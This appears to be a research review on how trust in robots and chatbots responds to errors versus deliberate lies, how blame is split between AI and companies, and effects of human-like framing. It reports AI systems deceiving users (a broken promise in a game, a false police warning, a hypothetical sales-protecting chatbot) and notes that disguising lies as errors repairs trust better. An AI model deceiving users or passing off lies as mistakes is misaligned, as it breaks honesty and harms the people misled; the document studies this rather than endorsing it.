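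A lie would probably reduce trust more than this choice did. The faster route served a mission that the participant shared, while the chatbot's false deadline serves only the shop. The partner also volunteered its reasons, whereas the customer has to discover the chatbot's on a website two months later. But nobody in the game discovered that they had been deliberately told a falsehood, so we can't be sure from these results.

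Other features of the experiment make the exact size of the effect uncertain:

- The sensor account was partly an apology, whereas the route account admitted that the partner had exposed the participant to danger but not that it had done anything wrong.
- The participants were mostly Dutch students. Soldiers, who may put a mission before their own safety, might have been more understanding about the faster route.
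- Participants gave lower ratings on the second mission, whichever account it contained. Kox and colleagues varied the order, so this should not favour either account much.

The recovery after the sensor account is also surprisingly large, given earlier studies of trust repair by robots. Esterwood, who combined those studies in a meta-analysis, told the University of Michigan that the methods do work but that their effect is "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Every mission included an account, so the rise of 0.7 points in benevolence may be partly due to the uneventful walk that followed the explosion. It is harder to explain the fall of 0.5 points after the route account by the uneventful walk.

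Other studies offer some support for the general pattern. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study of people working with a robot, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that violations of integrity did more damage to moral trust, while violations of competence affected trust in the robot's performance. Kox and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a robot's selfish behaviour lowered ratings of its benevolence and integrity more than ratings of its ability.

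### Why one lie may outweigh one slip

A theory about trust between people may explain the pattern. Some earlier studies had found that an apology restores trust better than a denial, and others had found the reverse. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) proposed that the better response depends on whether the offence concerns competence or integrity.

People appear to judge skill and honesty by opposite rules. A skilled person can do well or badly, depending on effort and luck, but an unskilled person can't do very well. One excellent performance is therefore good evidence of skill, while one poor performance is only weak evidence against it. Dishonest people often behave honestly because someone is watching or because they wouldn't gain from cheating, so an honest act is weak evidence of honesty. But people assume that an honest person never cheats, so they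 treat a single dishonest act as strong evidence of dishonesty.

Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to update a belief on new evidence, shows how large this asymmetry can be. Suppose that the customer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the shop's chatbot is careless. A careless chatbot misquotes a deadline in 30% of conversations, and a careful one in 10%. The figures are invented, but they let us compute what she should think after it misquotes hers:

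P(careless | slip) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.43

Now suppose instead that she starts with a 20% chance that the chatbot is dishonest. A dishonest chatbot lies about the deadline in 30% of conversations, while an honest one almost never does, say in 0.5% because of some odd instruction that nobody noticed:

P(dishonest | lie) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.005) = 0.94

The careless chatbot slips exactly as often as the dishonest one lies, but careful chatbots also slip fairly often, while honest ones hardly ever lie. So after one slip, the customer should still think the chatbot is more likely careful than careless, but after one lie, she should be nearly certain that it is dishonest.

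#### When admitting it costs too much

The same numbers show why an apology might help in one case and hurt in the other. An apology confirms that the offence happened, while a denial leaves some doubt. Suppose that a denial leaves the customer 50% sure that the chatbot did what she suspects. If it didn't do it, she should think it slightly better than she did at the start, with a chance of about 16% that it is careless or 15% that it is dishonest. Averaging over the two possibilities gives the following:

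| Suspected offence | Chance of a bad system after a denial | After an admission | Cost of admitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | 30% careless | 43% careless | 13 percentage points |
| A lie | 54% dishonest | 94% dishonest | 39 percentage points |

An apology also has a benefit that isn't in the table. By expressing regret, it suggests that the offence won't happen again. Kim and colleagues argue that this benefit outweighs the loss of trust from admitting a failure of competence, but not the loss from admitting a failure of integrity.

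Their experiments supported this. As Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) recount in *I Don't Believe You*, participants played a hiring manager and watched an interview with an accountant accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly. They trusted the accountant more after an apology than after a denial if the alleged cause was ignorance of the tax code, but more after a denial if the accountant had allegedly done it on purpose. According to Fuoli et al., later experiments on trust between people have consistently found that denial works better than apology against accusations of deliberate abuse.

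This holds only while the accusation remains unproven. Kim and colleagues also found that when evidence of guilt turned up later, people trusted the accused more if they had apologised than if they had denied it. A denial is therefore risky when such evidence could turn up. The customer's chatbot would be unwise to deny having said 14 days, since she can scroll up and read it.

It could still deny intent, however. By saying "I was reading last year's policy", it would admit a mistake and implicitly deny lying. The sensor explanation in the military game has the same form, which may be part of why it restored perceived benevolence and integrity so well. This makes it tempting to design a system that passes off its lies as errors.

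#### Do the same rules apply to machines?

Kim's argument about competence assumes that skilled people have bad days. A chatbot doesn't get tired or lose interest, and many people expect software either to work or not to work. If the customer believes that a careful chatbot would misquote a deadline in only 2% of conversations, a single misquote raises their estimate of the chance that it is careless from 20% to 79%. In this case an error would do almost as much damage as a lie, though it would damage the customer's view of the chatbot's competence rather than its honesty.

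Kox and colleagues cite a study in which people judged a robot more harshly than a human for a failure of ability, but less harshly for a failure of integrity or benevolence. In their own game, ability ratings also recovered least completely after the sensor account, ending a full point below where they began. So a deliberate falsehood may reduce trust in a machine's benevolence and integrity more than an error does, without reducing overall trust more. A person who only needs a chatbot to get dates right might reasonably prefer one that lies only about refunds to one that gets dates wrong at random.

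### A robot that broke its promise

Sebo and colleagues tested Kim's theory with a robot whose actions actually affected people. They recruited 82 participants around Yale University to play ten one-minute rounds of a tablet game against Echo, a small humanoid robot, in which both players shot asteroids for points. Occasionally, one player received a bonus and could use it either to blast every asteroid on the screen or to freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Participants earned about 90 points on average from blasting and 58 from freezing, so freezing was mostly a way to annoy the opponent.

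Before the third round, Echo promised not to freeze the participant. It then froze them at its first opportunity. Half of the participants heard it exclaim that it had hit the wrong button, and the other half heard it celebrate. After the round, Echo either apologised or denied pressing the button. The harm was the same in all four groups, so this is a fairly direct comparison between an apparent error and an apparent choice.

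In the next round, the participant received a bonus and had a chance to retaliate:

| What Echo said | Share who froze Echo in the next round |
|---|---|
| "Wrong button", then apologised | 14% |
| "Wrong button", then denied it | 29% |
| Celebrated, then apologised | 30% |
| Celebrated, then denied it | 60% |

45% of those who had heard Echo celebrate froze it in return, compared with 21% of those who had heard that the offence was a mistake. An apparently deliberate offence changed what people did as well as what they said. Researchers couldn't test this effect on behaviour with the military game. But at the two later opportunities, the groups no longer differed significantly in how often they froze Echo.

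Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after the game. Among those who received an apology, trust averaged 3.5 out of 7 if Echo had claimed a mistake and 2.9 if it had celebrated (p = .042), both below the middle of the scale. This comparison bears most directly on whether apparent intent reduces trust, and the difference is in the expected direction, but it would not be significant after a strict correction for the six possible comparisons between groups.

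When Echo had said it made a mistake, an apology earned more trust than a denial, as Kim's theory predicts. When it had celebrated, a denial earned slightly more trust, which also fits the theory, but the difference could be due to chance. Yet the people who heard Echo celebrate and then deny what it had done had been by far the most likely to retaliate by freezing it. Sebo and colleagues suggest that people froze Echo as an immediate reaction but had time to reflect when they answered the questionnaire.

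Another possibility is that the denial was unbelievable. The accountant's accusers had no proof, but Echo's opponents had just watched their own spaceship stop and heard Echo cheer about it. Esposito and colleagues describe a small experiment in which a robot's denial was similarly hard to believe, because it blamed its human partner for its own mistake. The 14 participants then entrusted it with fewer tokens in a game and rated it less trustworthy, kind and responsible, though no less intelligent. In the study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, a robot's denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation, whether the offence concerned competence or integrity.

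#### Who thought that Echo had lied?

Sebo and colleagues also asked participants how strongly they agreed that Echo had lied to them. Those who agreed more strongly trusted Echo less, with a correlation of −0.56. This is one of the few direct measurements of the link between perceived lying and trust in a machine. The causal direction is uncertain, because people who already disliked Echo may have been more willing to call it a liar.

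The average answer was 5.6 out of 7, so most participants thought Echo had lied. Those who had heard it blame the wrong button and apologise still averaged 5.1. Perhaps they didn't believe the story about the button. They may also have meant only that Echo broke its word by freezing them after saying it wouldn't. A promise isn't false when it's made unless the speaker already intends to break it, and participants couldn't know what Echo had intended.

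Participants who heard Echo celebrate and then apologise, admitting that it had done what it had promised not to do, were the most convinced that it had lied, with an average of 6.5. Those who heard it celebrate and then deny everything averaged only 5.1, although the denial was itself a plain falsehood. Confessing seems to have made the broken promise more prominent. Denial would look like a good strategy if Sebo and colleagues had measured only accusations of lying, but they also recorded who froze Echo, and those results suggest that it was not.

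About a quarter of the participants said that they had also promised not to freeze Echo. They trusted Echo more than the other participants did, and 90% of them never froze it, compared with 52% of the others. Sebo and colleagues think that those who made the promise were probably just trusting people. If so, how much trust is lost after an apparently deliberate offence depends a good deal on who suffers it.

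### A lie about the police

In a study by Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023), 341 people online and 20 in person drove in a simulator with a robotic assistant that lied to them, warning of police on the road. A review by Esposito and colleagues reports that 45% of the in-person drivers and 31% of the online ones complied with the false warning. In-person drivers said they did so because the assistant knew more about the situation than they did. The review adds that in an earlier study without an assistant, "only 11% exceeded speed limits". This must be a mistake for 11% keeping to the limit, since otherwise the warning would have made people drive faster.

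At the end of the drive, participants learned that the warning was false, and the assistant gave one of five responses: no apology, a basic apology for the deception, an emotional apology, an apology with an explanation, or an apology that did not admit to any deception. Trust fell whichever response people received, both online and in person. The in-person group was too small for a useful comparison of the responses, but online, the apology without an admission had a different effect from the others.

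Published accounts disagree about the direction of this difference. According to a press release about the study, the apology without an admission repaired trust best. Esposito and colleagues write that it left trust significantly lower than the other responses did. However, their table reports a difference in how much trust changed, and a smaller change would mean that people lost less trust. The reviewers may have misread a smaller loss as a lower level, so the press release is probably right.

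If it is, the result fits Kim's theory well. A driver who hears only "sorry" can suppose that the assistant's sensors were wrong, but an apology for deception rules that out. All the drivers had received the same false warning, so this is close to a comparison between an apparent error and an admitted lie, and the admitted lie lowered trust more.

One weakness of the comparison is that nobody told the drivers who received the bare apology that the falsehood had been an error, so some may have worked out that the assistant had lied and was being evasive. The comparison also doesn't show that concealment is a good long-term policy. Apologising for a lie as if it were an error is a second deception, and the bare apology can keep its advantage only until people learn the truth. In Kim's second result, later evidence of guilt favoured those who had apologised openly.

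### When does a falsehood look deliberate?

In these experiments, the machine usually tells people whether it acted on purpose. An older robot experiment suggests that people who have to judge intent for themselves treat spoken falsehoods leniently. Short and colleagues (2010, summarised by Esposito and colleagues) had a robot play rock-paper-scissors with students and cheat, either by misreporting the result of a round in its own favour or by changing its hand to a winning one after seeing the student's move.

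The robot stood to gain the same thing in both versions. Students who saw it change its hand tended to call this cheating and to describe it with active verbs, as something the robot wanted and planned. Those who heard it announce the wrong result were more likely to think it had made a mistake, such as failing to recognise a gesture, and less likely to attribute negative personality traits to it.

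Users normally have only a chatbot's words to judge it by. If people generally take a machine's false words for a malfunction, they will usually react to a chatbot that lies to protect sales as mildly as they would to an error, and lose less trust in it than they should. The extra loss of trust from deliberate falsehoods would mostly affect systems that confess or leave visible evidence of a choice. This could change if chatbots also process returns, because a record that contradicts the chatbot's words would be as hard to excuse as the robot's changing hand.

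People can also be suspicious of a machine without suspecting intent. In another experiment in the same review, a robot refereed a game of whack-a-mole and sometimes secretly awarded wins to players who had been losing. Players became more suspicious when it switched from honest to biased refereeing, but the more suspicious players also tended to agree that it was malfunctioning. Asking players only whether they trusted the referee would not have shown whether they thought it was cheating or malfunctioning.

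### Lies that people accept

The whack-a-mole players were just as willing to play again after learning that the robot had lied, probably because it lied to make the game fairer. This result counts against any simple rule that deliberate falsehoods reduce trust more.

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, a 2024 experiment by Rosero and others, looked at such differences more directly. Each of its 498 participants read one of three stories and rated how deceptive the robot was and how far they approved of its behaviour:

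- A care robot looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. When she asks when her husband will be home, it says that he will be back soon, although it knows that he died about three years ago.
- A robot cleans a holiday rental and secretly films the guest.
- A robot that works in a shop complains that it will be sore tomorrow, although it can't feel anything, and a worried colleague tells it to stop carrying a couch.

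Participants found the secret filming the most deceptive and approved of it least. They rated the other two behaviors about equally deceptive, but they generally approved of the lie to Maria and disapproved of the shop robot's complaints. The lie to Maria, the only behavior they generally approved of, was also the closest of the three to an ordinary lie, because the robot deliberately said something false about the world.

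Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, so the ranking may reflect details of the stories, such as dementia, hidden cameras and couches, more than the kinds of deception. The participants also judged as outsiders and rated approval instead of trust. Someone may approve of the lie to Maria and still not want a robot that would tell it to them. Still, it seems clear that people can regard a falsehood as deliberate without condemning it if they think it benefits the person who hears it.

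This suggests that participants in the military game saw the partner that chose the faster route as less benevolent specifically because it put something else before their safety. Their view of its benevolence might have fallen much less if it had deliberately misled them to keep them away from danger. Similarly, the customer would probably forgive a chatbot that told her 14 days so that she would hurry and not miss the real deadline. She would not have that reason to forgive a chatbot that said it to save a sale, though she may not blame the chatbot alone. In the story about secret filming, 80.1% of participants also blamed the owner of the house or the robot's programmer, according to an article from QUT, an Australian university.

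## Who is blamed when an AI that seems to have a mind gets things wrong?

Most people blame the humans behind an AI system more than they blame the system. They blame the system somewhat more when it seems to have a mind, but it is doubtful that they then blame the company less. Nearly all the experiments use stories about injury, pollution or discrimination, so applying the results to false statements takes some guesswork.

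### Whom users hold responsible for false answers

*Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States about who was responsible for its misleading answers. About half (50.45%) chose ChatGPT's designers, 21.36% chose ChatGPT itself and 10% chose users. The other 18% or so presumably include people who chose the company behind ChatGPT, since the paper distinguishes it from the designers.

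Although the paper's title suggests lying, Zhan and colleagues' survey covers any false, inaccurate or misleading output. They call this "banal deception", a term for cases where a technology gives people false beliefs without any motive to do so. An answer based on last year's returns policy would count. The most common kinds were oversimplification, which 54% of respondents had encountered, and outdated information, which 47% had encountered. Only 16% reported invented stories. The survey shows whom people hold responsible for falsehoods in general, but not how many of them thought ChatGPT had meant to mislead them.

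The researchers also included only people who had used ChatGPT in the past six months and believed it had given them deceptive answers. This restriction most affects the figures on later use. After such an answer, 54.1% continued to use ChatGPT, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped. Anyone who had stopped using ChatGPT more than six months earlier could not take part, so the share of users who stop is probably higher than 7.3%.

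Zhan and colleagues found that people who very often encountered deceptive answers from AI tended to blame the designers, while those who rarely did tended to blame the company. Perhaps repeated falsehoods look like a design fault. Whom people held responsible also varied with education, but not with age or gender.

### A machine with a name and a dog

The survey did not measure whether the 21% who held ChatGPT responsible saw more of a mind in it than the others did. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo tested the effect of a perceived mind by changing how stories described an AI. In one story, a university's AI gave people of high social status priority for COVID-19 vaccines. Some participants read only that the university had used an AI, while others read that the AI was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who enjoys hiking, likes coffee and has a dog.

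The description modestly raised ratings of the AI's mind, which averaged 3.0 out of 7 with it and 2.3 without it among the 163 participants. Those who read about Tay also blamed the AI more, by 0.66 points on a 7-point scale (p = .02), a small effect, but they did not like or trust it any less. A study that measures only trust would therefore miss the increase in blame.

A software program with a dog is strange, and some participants may just have been playing along. But *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) found a similar effect with a much smaller change. In the study, 145 people read short descriptions of accidents, including one in which a metal rod on a production line impales a worker's shoulder. The descriptions were identical except that they called the equipment either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". On 7-point scales, participants rated the robots 0.27 points higher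 than the machines on agency and 0.29 points higher on blame. A second study with 143 people had nearly the same result.

In a third study, 282 people read about an armed military robot. One version of the robot had better sensors, planned its own movements better and needed less human oversight. Participants rated its agency before they learned that it had fired its gun during a raid and that a girl had died of her wounds. They gave the more sophisticated robot 4.2 out of 7 for agency, against 3.2 for the cruder one, and blamed it more (3.5 against 3.0, or a third of a standard deviation). Some of the extra blame may be due to the difference in oversight rather than perceived mind, since a robot that works with less supervision has more control over what happens.

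#### What the machine knew

People seem to care a great deal about whether the machine knew what it was doing. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, analysed answers from 513 people in the United States who had read about Jarvis, the manager of a company's potato fields. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions, Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot that can make its own decisions. The versions also differ in whether Jarvis knows about the pollution, and in whether people fall ill or are spared because heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser.

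With the other factors set aside, whether Jarvis knew about the risk accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame. Whether Jarvis was a human, a firm or a robot accounted for only about 4%. Participants blamed all three more when Jarvis had known. Few thought that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water, even in the versions where Jarvis knew, so the extra blame was mostly for recklessness rather than malice.

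The two versions of the refund story differ in much the same way, since only the chatbot that protects sales has the right deadline. If the customer learned this, she would probably blame that chatbot considerably more than one that had read an old page, even if she didn't think it wished her harm.

Stuart and Kneer also unexpectedly found that when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the human or the firm, and less than they blamed the same robot when nobody fell ill. The second difference was only just significant where the robot knew about the risk (p = .047) and not significant where it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are real victims, people play down the robot's guilt because they want to find a human who can answer for the damage. If this is right, a customer who has lost money may be less inclined to blame the chatbot than one who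 found the real deadline in time.

#### Thinking or feeling?

The studies differ on which part of a perceived mind makes people blame a machine. Dawtry and Callan found that it was agency. People who rated a machine's agency one point higher blamed it about half a point more, while ratings of experience did not help predict blame once agency was taken into account. In another of Joo's studies, which measured perceived mind without trying to change it, experience mattered more. An extra point of perceived experience went with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI, compared with about 1 for agency.

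One explanation is that almost nobody thought the industrial machines in Dawtry and Callan's stories could feel anything. If everyone gives a machine the lowest score for experience, experience can't explain why some people blame it more than others. Joo's measure of experience was also broader, because one of its two questions was whether the AI had a personality. It is easier to believe that a chatbot has a personality than that it can feel pain, so Joo's result may reflect beliefs about personality more than beliefs about feeling.

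### Does the company get off more lightly?

Joo was concerned that companies might use AI systems as scapegoats, and two of the three studies seem to support this concern. In the correlational study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled pictures of African Americans as gorillas. With each extra point of perceived mind, the AI's share of responsibility rose by 3.8 percentage points and the company's fell by 3.0. The programmer's and the government's shares did not fall significantly. In the last study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. When the AI was described as Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar, participants again gave it a larger share of the responsibility and the company a smaller one.

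In both studies, however, participants had to divide exactly 100% among the parties. Suppose the customer with the shoes would rate the shop's blame 6 out of 7 and the chatbot's 2. Their shares of the combined blame are then 75% and 25%. Now suppose giving the chatbot a name and a cheerful personality raises its score to 4, while the shop's stays at 6. The shares become 60% and 40%. The shop's share has fallen by 15 percentage points, although the customer blames it as much as before.

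In the study with Tay, where Joo let participants rate each party separately, they did not blame the company significantly less. If anything, they blamed the humans slightly more. The result with Tony is also weaker than it looks because Joo used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction. On an ordinary two-tailed test, neither the AI's larger share of the blame nor the company's smaller one would be significant. A one-tailed test is especially hard to justify for the company, since Joo had not predicted which of the human parties would be blamed less.

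Other studies with separate ratings have mixed results:

| Study | What differed between versions | How people assigned blame | Effect on the machine | Effect on humans or companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joo, Tay | Name, age and hobbies | Separate ratings | More blame | No significant change |
| Joo, Tony | Name, hobby and stated awareness | Shares of 100% | Larger share | Smaller share for the company |
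| Dawtry and Callan, accidents | "Autonomous robot" or "machine" | Separate ratings | More blame | No change for the safety manager |
| Dawtry and Callan, military raid | Robot's sophistication | Separate ratings | More blame | No change for the officer or the operator |
| Petersen and Almor, health advice | Grammar of the story | Separate ratings | More responsibility, but only among people with little AI experience | Less responsibility for the company |

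The clearest null result is for the safety manager, whom participants blamed only 0.03 points more when the accident involved a robot. The data rule out a reduction in blame of more than about 0.1 points. But a manager or an officer is a person with a definite duty, and people may judge a company differently.

Petersen and Almor provide the best evidence that a company can benefit when its AI seems to have a mind. In their study, 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put many patients in hospital. On scales up to 100, the students rated the company's responsibility at 70 on average, the AI's at 49 and the patients' at 43. They held the company less responsible when the sentences presented the AI as an agent rather than an instrument (p = .036). Each party was rated on its own scale, so the company's rating didn't have to fall when another party's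 rose.

These results don't look much like scapegoating, though. The wording made students with little experience of AI hold the AI more responsible, but it was mainly students with more experience whom it made hold the company less responsible. If blame had moved from the company to the AI, the same students should have shown both changes. The averages for the two wordings also hardly differed, and the effects emerged only in a statistical model that accounted for experience. A general questionnaire about the students' tendency to see human traits in things did not predict their answers.

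Blame may move more easily between humans. Dawtry and Callan cite research on self-driving cars in which people blamed the driver less and the manufacturer more when the car was more autonomous. Similarly, in a study of AI agents, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants saw the developer as a major cause of the outcome, although the developer was far back in the chain of events. Seeing the developer this way reduced how much they attributed to the user, but not how much they attributed to the AI.

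The same paper distinguishes three levels of AI agency. At the low level, a human sets the goal and the means. At the moderate level, the human sets the goal and the AI chooses the means. At the high level, the AI chooses both. Participants saw the human as the greater cause at the low level and the AI as the greater cause at the other two. A shop that tells its chatbot to protect sales, without telling it to misquote deadlines, has set the goal and left the means to the chatbot. The customer might then see the chatbot as the main cause of the false date, but she would see the shop as the main cause if it had dictated the date. These judgements are about cause, however, and she could still think the shop deserves most of the blame.

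### Does suspicion create the mind?

A customer may blame a chatbot because she sees a mind in it, but she may also start to see a mind in it because she suspects it misled her on purpose.

Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022), in *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested this second possibility in three experiments. In the first, 276 American adults read about George, a factory robot that kills a worker called Lucy. In one version, George has learned that he can work faster without Lucy's interference and intentionally crushes her head. In another, he malfunctions, fails to recognise her and crushes her head by accident. A control version gives no cause. In the second experiment, Lucy escapes with a minor injury, and in the third, the victim is a company.

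In all three experiments, participants blamed the AI more when the harm seemed intentional. They also blamed the company and, most of all, the developers. In two of the experiments, perceived experience helped explain the link between intent and blame, but perceived agency did not. People seemed more willing to credit a robot with feelings after it apparently harmed someone on purpose.

This may be partly due to how the first story was written. The intentional version ends with a statement that it is unclear whether George feels remorse, which suggests that he might. The accidental version contains no such hint. Also, the agency questions covered abilities such as recognising people and reasoning, and every participant had already read that George is highly intelligent and can recognise faces. That left little room for the intentional version to raise his agency score. The result is therefore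 weaker evidence that apparent intent makes people see feelings in particular than that it makes them see more of a mind overall.

When the victim was a company, apparent intent no longer led people to see more of a mind in the AI, but it still led them to blame it. Intent must therefore be able to increase blame in some other way. People may think deliberate harm deserves more blame, whatever else they believe about the machine.

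Stuart and Kneer describe two earlier experiments on the same question. In one, by van der Woerdt and Haselager, people who saw a robot fail at a task blamed it more, and credited it with more agency, when it seemed not to have tried than when it seemed unable to do the task. This agrees with Sullivan and Fosso Wamba. In the other, by Swiderska and Küster, people saw less of a mind in malevolent robots than in benevolent ones. The two results are compatible if people see more of a mind in a robot that seems to have any purpose than in one that malfunctions, and more in a robot whose purpose seems kind than in one whose purpose seems cruel.

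#### Which experiments can tell the difference?

An experiment that only measures perceived mind and blame can't show which came first. The military study by Dawtry and Callan avoids this problem because participants rated the robot's agency before they knew that anyone had died, so the death can't have influenced their ratings. In George's story, by contrast, researchers kept the robot the same in each version, varied its apparent intent and then measured how much of a mind people saw in it.

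Neither design shows whether intent increases blame *because* it makes people see a mind. If intent separately increased blame and the perception of a mind, people who saw more of a mind would still tend to blame the robot more. A better test would vary the machine's apparent mind and its apparent intent independently. Ayad and Plaks (2025) come closest in *Attributions of intent and moral responsibility to AI agents*, which studied both an AI agent's level of intentionality and its social and psychological features.

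Their results complicate the idea that a more human-like machine attracts more blame. According to Ayad (2024), a dataset description with the same title, people appeared to judge an AI agent more leniently if it was part of a human social network. To explain this, the follow-up studies tested whether people saw the agent's mind as distinct from its programmers' minds and whether they thought it had free will. Whether the minds are seen as distinct also matters in the refund case. If the customer thinks the chatbot only carries out the shop's wishes, she may see intent behind the false deadline but blame only the shop.

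One could test this with the refund story. Some participants would read about a plain chatbot and others about one with a name and a personality. Within each group, half would learn that the wrong deadline came from an old page, and half that it came from an instruction to protect sales. Everyone would rate how much the chatbot seems to have a mind and how much blame the chatbot, the shop and the software's maker each deserve. If the personality increased blame only when there was a sales instruction, this would suggest that seeming to have a mind matters mainly because it makes an intention believable.

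### From injuries to false statements

Of the experiments in this section, only the one about Dr. A.I. clearly concerns harm from something an AI told people. The others concern harmful acts and biased decisions. In Kneer's study with the hotel receptionist story, participants blamed a lying robot about as much as a lying human, which suggests that some of the results also apply to false statements. But false statements differ from harmful acts and biased decisions in ways that could change who is blamed.

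People have a reason to blame the person an AI misled, because a false deadline costs a customer money only if she believes it, whereas a robot can injure a worker who does nothing. The average of 43 out of 100 for Dr. A.I.'s patients suggests that some people do blame the person misled, even when that person has ended up in hospital. Only 10% of the ChatGPT users surveyed held users responsible, but they could apparently name only one party, so others may have thought that users were partly at fault.

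The cause of a physical accident is also clearer. Everyone in the stories can see that the robot hit Lucy or that the gun fired, but the customer has to guess where the false date came from. If she guesses that the chatbot didn't know the right date, as the interviews about the volcano hotel suggest many people would, its apparent knowledge can't add much to the blame.

The kind of machine may also matter. Ladak and colleagues found that people credit some AI systems with surprisingly high moral agency, the capacity to do right and wrong, and that how much they credit a system with varies with how much of a mind they see in it. A result for a factory robot may therefore not hold for a shop's chatbot. The harms also differ in severity, and people are less likely to look for a responsible human after a lost refund than after a death.

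I expect that, as in the main result, people will blame a chatbot more for a falsehood if it seems to have a mind. The original effect was small, and its size could easily be different here.

### The airline and its chatbot

Air Canada has tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's words. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It answered that passengers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page on the airline's website with the real rule, which did not allow applications after travel. The airline refused to pay, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

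In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, held the airline responsible for everything on the site, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

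The tribunal did not blame the customer for failing to follow the link either. The airline had not explained why people should have to check one part of its website against another.

Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. This did not require proof that anyone had meant to mislead Moffatt. On the same reasoning, the customer with the shoes could complain about the shop whether its chatbot had read an old page or was protecting sales, although an instruction to mislead customers might also support a more serious claim. In *The Phantom Agent*, legal scholars Gervais and Nay (2026) similarly avoid the question of what a machine intends by describing "machine intent" in contract law as a fiction.

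A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and it determines who has to pay, not who people are angry with. Giving a chatbot a name and a hobby might shift some of the customers' anger onto it, but the shop would still owe them the money.

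## Does presenting an AI as human-like change how people take its falsehoods?

Presenting an AI as human-like changes what people think it is and sometimes makes its answers seem more accurate, but it seems to have little effect on whether people follow its advice. In some experiments, people stayed more loyal to a human-like system after it failed, and in others they resented it more. The user's mood probably explains part of this difference.

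Some of the confusion comes from the word "human-like", which can refer to at least three things. A shop could describe its chatbot as an assistant who understands customers. It could give the chatbot a voice and have it say "I". Or a customer could come to believe that the chatbot has thoughts and feelings, whatever description and voice the shop chose. Waytz, Heafner and Epley complained in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014) that earlier researchers had given robots a human-like appearance without checking whether people then saw essential human qualities in them.

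People also see a mind in systems that look nothing like a person. In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, participants gave the highest agency score of 14 AI systems to Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy. They gave the highest experience score to a robot dog, but still thought it was much less able to feel than an ant.

### How people describe the system

No study has yet tested whether the word "lie" changes reactions to a falsehood, but experiments have tested human-like descriptions of the systems themselves. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, wrote short pitches for 16 imaginary products, including AI tutors, drones and health apps. Each product had a technical description and a human-like one, in which it might "know", "decide" or "tell" users things. The 954 participants saw the products in pairs, with one described technically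 and the other in human-like terms. They chose the product they would rather trust for their own use, the one they thought would give users better output, or both.

Participants chose the human-like description 51% of the time on both questions, no more than chance would explain. Preferences varied by product. People favoured human-like descriptions of personal assistants and recommender systems, but in one of the two studies they favoured technical descriptions of drones. In the second study, the researchers swapped the types of human-like language between products, and participants still preferred the human-like descriptions of assistants when choosing for themselves. The product may matter more than the exact wording, though with so many comparisons a few differences would look significant by chance.

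Participants had to choose a product even if they distrusted both, and some said they had picked the one they distrusted less. One would "trust AI more to transport goods than people". Differences like that could easily hide a small effect of wording. The participants also never used the products, so the study can't show how they would have reacted to a false answer.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured both the mental capacities people attributed to language models and what people did with faulty answers. In the first experiment, 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI watched either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The researchers modelled these videos on Dennett's physical, design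 and intentional stances. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

| Group of capacities | After the companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Emotional, including intentions, beliefs and self-awareness | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Physiological | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings, but not the physiological ones. The "emotional" ratings also cover having intentions and holding beliefs, both of which lying requires. Presenting AI as a companion may therefore make it slightly easier to imagine it lying, but the average emotional rating was still close to the bottom of the scale.

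People who had watched the companion video ascribed more of a mind to the models but did not trust their output more. They rated their trust at 4.3 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for those who had watched the tool video. The other two groups were in between.

In the second experiment, nine months later, 604 new participants answered eight obscure factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half also contradicted themselves, such as one stating that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is banned. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had watched. Whether Theta was right made no reliable difference to agreement, presumably because few people knew the answers. Contradictions reduced agreement from 85% to 62%.

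The one difference was that people who had watched the machine video agreed with only 57% of the self-contradictory answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the video may have encouraged scepticism. But the same people agreed with 87% of the consistent answers, so they seem to have become more discriminating rather than more suspicious in general. This would not have helped the customer with the shoes, because her chatbot's answer was wrong but did not contradict itself.

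Using Theta also seems to have weakened the companion video's effect. Participants who answered the questions before rating language models gave them lower cognitive scores than those who had only watched the video (5.4 versus 5.8). Experiencing a system's faults first-hand may affect people's ratings more than how the system is advertised.

### How the system speaks

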